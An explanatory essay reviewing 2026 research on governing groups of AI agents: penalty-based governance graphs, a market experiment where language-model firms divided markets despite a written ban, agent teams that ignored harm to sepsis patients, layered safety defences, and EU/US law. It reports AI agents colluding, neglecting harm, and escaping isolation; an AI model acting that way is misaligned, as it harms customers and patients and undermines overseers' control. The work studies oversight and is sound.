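A developer's promise to adopt what the public wants means little if breaking it has no consequences, and the same is true of requirements placed on AI agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between norms and rules that Elinor Ostrom and Sue Crawford drew in 1995. A norm sets out who must do what, and when. A rule also has an "or else", which is a penalty for breaking it. "Skippers must land no more than ten tonnes a week" is a norm, and it becomes a rule when the port adds that anyone who lands more will lose her licence for a month.

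Pierucci and colleagues, like Törnberg, doubt that concern for reputation will make AI agents follow norms the way it does for people. They think training and written instructions give agents only norms, which capable agents may set aside when another goal matters more. They would therefore rely on penalties that the agents can foresee.

### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues' design, a governance graph, sets out the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A breach moves the agent one step closer to suspension, and good behaviour or the passage of time moves it back.

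A public file, the manifest, lists the standings, the moves and the penalties. A detector, the Oracle, compares the agents' public conduct with the manifest. When it finds a breach, a second program, the Controller, applies the penalty. The Controller can apply only penalties listed in the manifest. Both programs record their evidence and decisions in a log that they can add to but not change. The design doesn't require anyone to examine the agents' internal workings.

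Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, give a condition for deterrence:

*chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule*

If two firms can each earn an extra €400 by colluding and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to cost each firm at least €800 to deter them. This calculation counts the gain from only one round of trading, so it sets the penalty too low if detection is slow. A firm that colludes for five rounds before the detector acts gains €2,000, so the penalty has to be at least €4,000.

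Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a graph is easier to check than a population of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, but a designer checks the graph only once. The saving is probably smaller than this suggests, because the gain from breaking a rule depends on who is in the market. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, the overcharge almost disappeared with five sellers instead of two. A designer would have to recalculate the penalties whenever the population changed.

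### A ban with and without penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price of each product falls as the total amount on sale rises. Firms can therefore earn more by jointly limiting production than by competing.

Language models ran two firms that sold the same two products, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply. Given the costs and demand, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. But an earlier study by Lin and others (2024) had found that language models tend to divide the market. Each firm often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, although the models couldn't communicate.

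The new experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, their instructions banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a governance graph imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and could suspend a firm for several rounds. The firms also received a notice each round with their standing and advice on how to improve it.

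The researchers measured collusion by how far one firm dominated each product and how unevenly each firm divided its output between the two products. They compared both figures with those of competing firms and sorted the runs into five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A split of 80 and 5 units falls in tier 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Ban with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
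| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the average tier in all six combinations of models, but they didn't make the firms law-abiding from the start. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one of these.

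The detector measured the same two quantities that determined the tier, and the notices to firms included advice to diversify their products. The experiment had no condition with notices but no fines, so it can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the advice. A ban with regular feedback might have done better than the one tested.

The tiers are also a doubtful measure of harm to customers. If each firm makes 80 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 5 of the other, the market gets 85 units of each, compared with about 73 under competition. The price is then about 58 instead of 63, even though the market counts as severely collusive. The experiment is good evidence that penalties can change whatever a detector measures, but much weaker evidence that customers gained.

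### Teams that left safety to someone else

The firms in the Cournot market had a reason to break the rules, but agents with a common goal can also go wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals.

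Teams of agents sacrificed the patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, the agents wrote a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from its record on another task.

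Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of this on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could act. Programmers assigned one module often never ran the finished program. Those that noticed it was missing patients sometimes ignored the problem or treated it as another agent's job. Each programmer's conduct was defensible, because developers usually want agents to stick to their assigned task.

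To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams on average, and this gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on that task but only 16% on the recommender, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the gap on the sepsis task but a poor one on the recommender. Neither figure proves a cause, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but didn't control who tested or fixed anything.

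The researchers then tested different ways of organizing the teams. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement improved safety by, compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
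| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers and had authority to change any part of the program. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, setting out what the whole system had to achieve. The document hardly affected testing or fixing, and seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious in their own modules.

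Other sensible measures did not reliably help. In some teams, agents reviewed each other's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. In others, every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system or had to report concerns to the manager. Making everyone responsible for safety worked less well than giving one agent that job and the power to do it.

"Safer" has a narrow meaning here, because a program that treated every patient for sepsis would get a perfect safety score. Some of the improvement may come from treating more people than a hospital could afford to treat. All the models also came from one company.

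A document without penalties helped these teams, whereas a ban without penalties had almost no effect in the Cournot market. Differences in the models and tasks could explain the contrast, as could the agents' incentives. The programmers gained nothing by letting patients die, while the firms had instructions to maximise profit. If incentives are the reason, a cooperative team mainly needs clear authority, while a market also needs penalties.

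### Four layers of defence

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, want to apply such controls to very large populations of agents. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other. Tests of single systems might miss this patchwork because nobody would have built it as a single system. They propose four layers of defence.

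| Layer | Examples | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents trade in a closed-off environment under identities tied to legal owners, and pay for harm they impose on others | Every useful connection to the outside world is also a way for harm to escape |
| Safety of each agent | Agents pass tests before they may trade, and overseers can shut them down | It may be impossible to contain a single agent completely |
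| Monitoring and oversight | Software watches for sudden jumps in collective ability, and trained people can intervene | Agents may act too fast or too often for people to check |
| Regulation | Governments set standards, assign liability and limit concentrations of power | Collective harm is hard to trace to its sources |

Several layers of safeguards are much safer than one if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. But if the agents, their monitors and the judges of their work all run on similar models, one weakness could defeat several layers at once. These correlated errors could bring the true figure much closer to one in ten.

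Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures are not fully developed, and their paper is a proposal that reports no experiments. The Cournot study tested only a small part of the scheme, penalties and a log, on two firms. OpenAI's test agents broke out of their supposed isolation in July 2026, which suggests the first layer could fail. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for a safety certificate.

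### What the law examines

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems and general-purpose models, and neither category is a group of independent agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Act has no separate category for agents, but its existing definitions cover them.

The Act comes closest to dealing with groups in its list of required technical documents, the European Commission's *Annex IV*. A provider must describe how its system interacts with other AI systems "that are not part of the AI system itself", so other agents count as the system's surroundings. A company that sold a team of nine agents as one product would presumably have to document the whole team. But if nine companies' agents interacted in a market, each company would describe only its own, and nobody would have to assess what the agents did together.

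Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* concentrates on such cases, in which agents cross company boundaries and no single party can see everything. Technical standards could fill some of the gap, but adamleonsmith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that the January 2026 drafts only partly cover chains of action involving several parties. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents because they gave users, academics and campaigners no structured way to report one. This omission is serious for collective harm because the people affected may notice the harm before any provider does.

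The main proposals in the United States also focus on individual models. Transformer described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators might see how one company's agents behave together, but would be badly placed to see how those agents behave with a rival's.

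Competition law does cover groups of firms, but it can usually do little when prices rise without an agreement, as the German petrol stations showed.

### Who pays for harm from many small actions

Suppose a rumour of a shortage leads the AI agents of a hundred pharmacies to order ten extra boxes of a medicine each. The wholesaler has only 800 spare boxes, so it runs out and some patients go without. A court would normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The shortage would have happened without any one pharmacy's order, because the other ninety-nine ordered 990 boxes, so under this test no single pharmacy caused it, even though they caused it together.

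With AI agents, it may also be unclear whose action it was, because the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the pharmacy that used it all contributed. *AI Agents*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles, which decentralised agents lack.

Tomašev and colleagues think company law offers a model. A court can hold a company liable without deciding which employee was at fault, and lawmakers could treat a collective of agents in the same way. This would work well for Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, which had one task and one operator, but badly for the hundred pharmacies, which have no common owner, budget or plan.

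Courts have sometimes divided responsibility without establishing who caused each injury. In 1980 California's Supreme Court heard a case brought by women whose mothers had taken DES, a harmful drug, but who could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Unlike those manufacturers, which had all sold a harmful product, the pharmacies had each placed an ordinary order.

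It may be easier to charge for small harms in advance. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent would pay a high fee if its text was 95% redundant and a low one if it added something new. Nobody would have to prove afterwards which entries had affected a particular search. The approach depends on measuring how much each agent adds to the harm, which is easier for duplicate text than for a shortage that nobody foresaw. Insurers could compensate victims in the remaining cases and charge riskier operators more.

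### Who controls the rules

One objection is that operators will capture the rules written for their agents. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that effective enforcement needs some central authority, which a powerful company could take over. A captured regulator might be worse than none, because the largest firm in a market could have the detector adjusted to catch mostly its rivals.

The best reply is to make such changes visible. Every entry in the governance log carries a code calculated from the manifest, which changes if anyone alters the rules. A small firm could see when the fines changed and that only its own had risen. Törnberg would add independent appeals and written reasons for decisions, but admits that appeals may reproduce the biases of those who hear them. These measures make capture easier to detect, but someone outside the operators' control still needs the power to reverse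 it.

Publishing the rules also has a drawback, because agents that know the exact threshold for a fine can stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to keep some triggers secret, as tax authorities do with their criteria for audits. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties but show the triggers only to an independent appeals body. Outsiders would then have to trust that body, so the operators shouldn't appoint it.

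The Cournot experiment didn't test whether its rules could resist capture by the firms, because the researchers wrote the rules and the firms couldn't lobby the researchers. Future experiments could let the firms vote on the fines they would pay.

Supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis object that rules depend on states to enforce them, and states may also drift away from human interests. An operator pays a fine because a court can seize its money. If a government comes to depend on a few AI companies and no longer needs its citizens, it may stop enforcing the rules that protect those citizens.

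Private enforcement can answer part of this objection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents leave a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they misbehave, and a market can exclude agents without going to court. But people still need a court if the market's owner wrongly keeps their deposits. A better reply is that citizens can win independent regulators, public records and rights of appeal while governments still need citizens, much as Norway had its institutions before it found oil. Those institutions might still not survive once governments can do without people. Rules against collusion also wouldn't give anyone a reason to employ people. A market of automated firms could pass every check on the governance graph and have no human workers or customers.

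The evidence moderately supports the institutional view that designed rules can steer small groups of AI agents. Penalties changed the firms' conduct where a written ban had failed, and a lead with real authority made teams safer. Claude models that protected patients when working alone often failed to do so in teams, which counts against the view that aligning each AI system is enough. People who rely on ordinary politics can fairly reply that fines and licences are among its oldest tools. The evidence only weakly supports the larger claim that rules can keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. None of the groups in these experiments included people, and the researchers who set the rules had nothing to gain by bending them.
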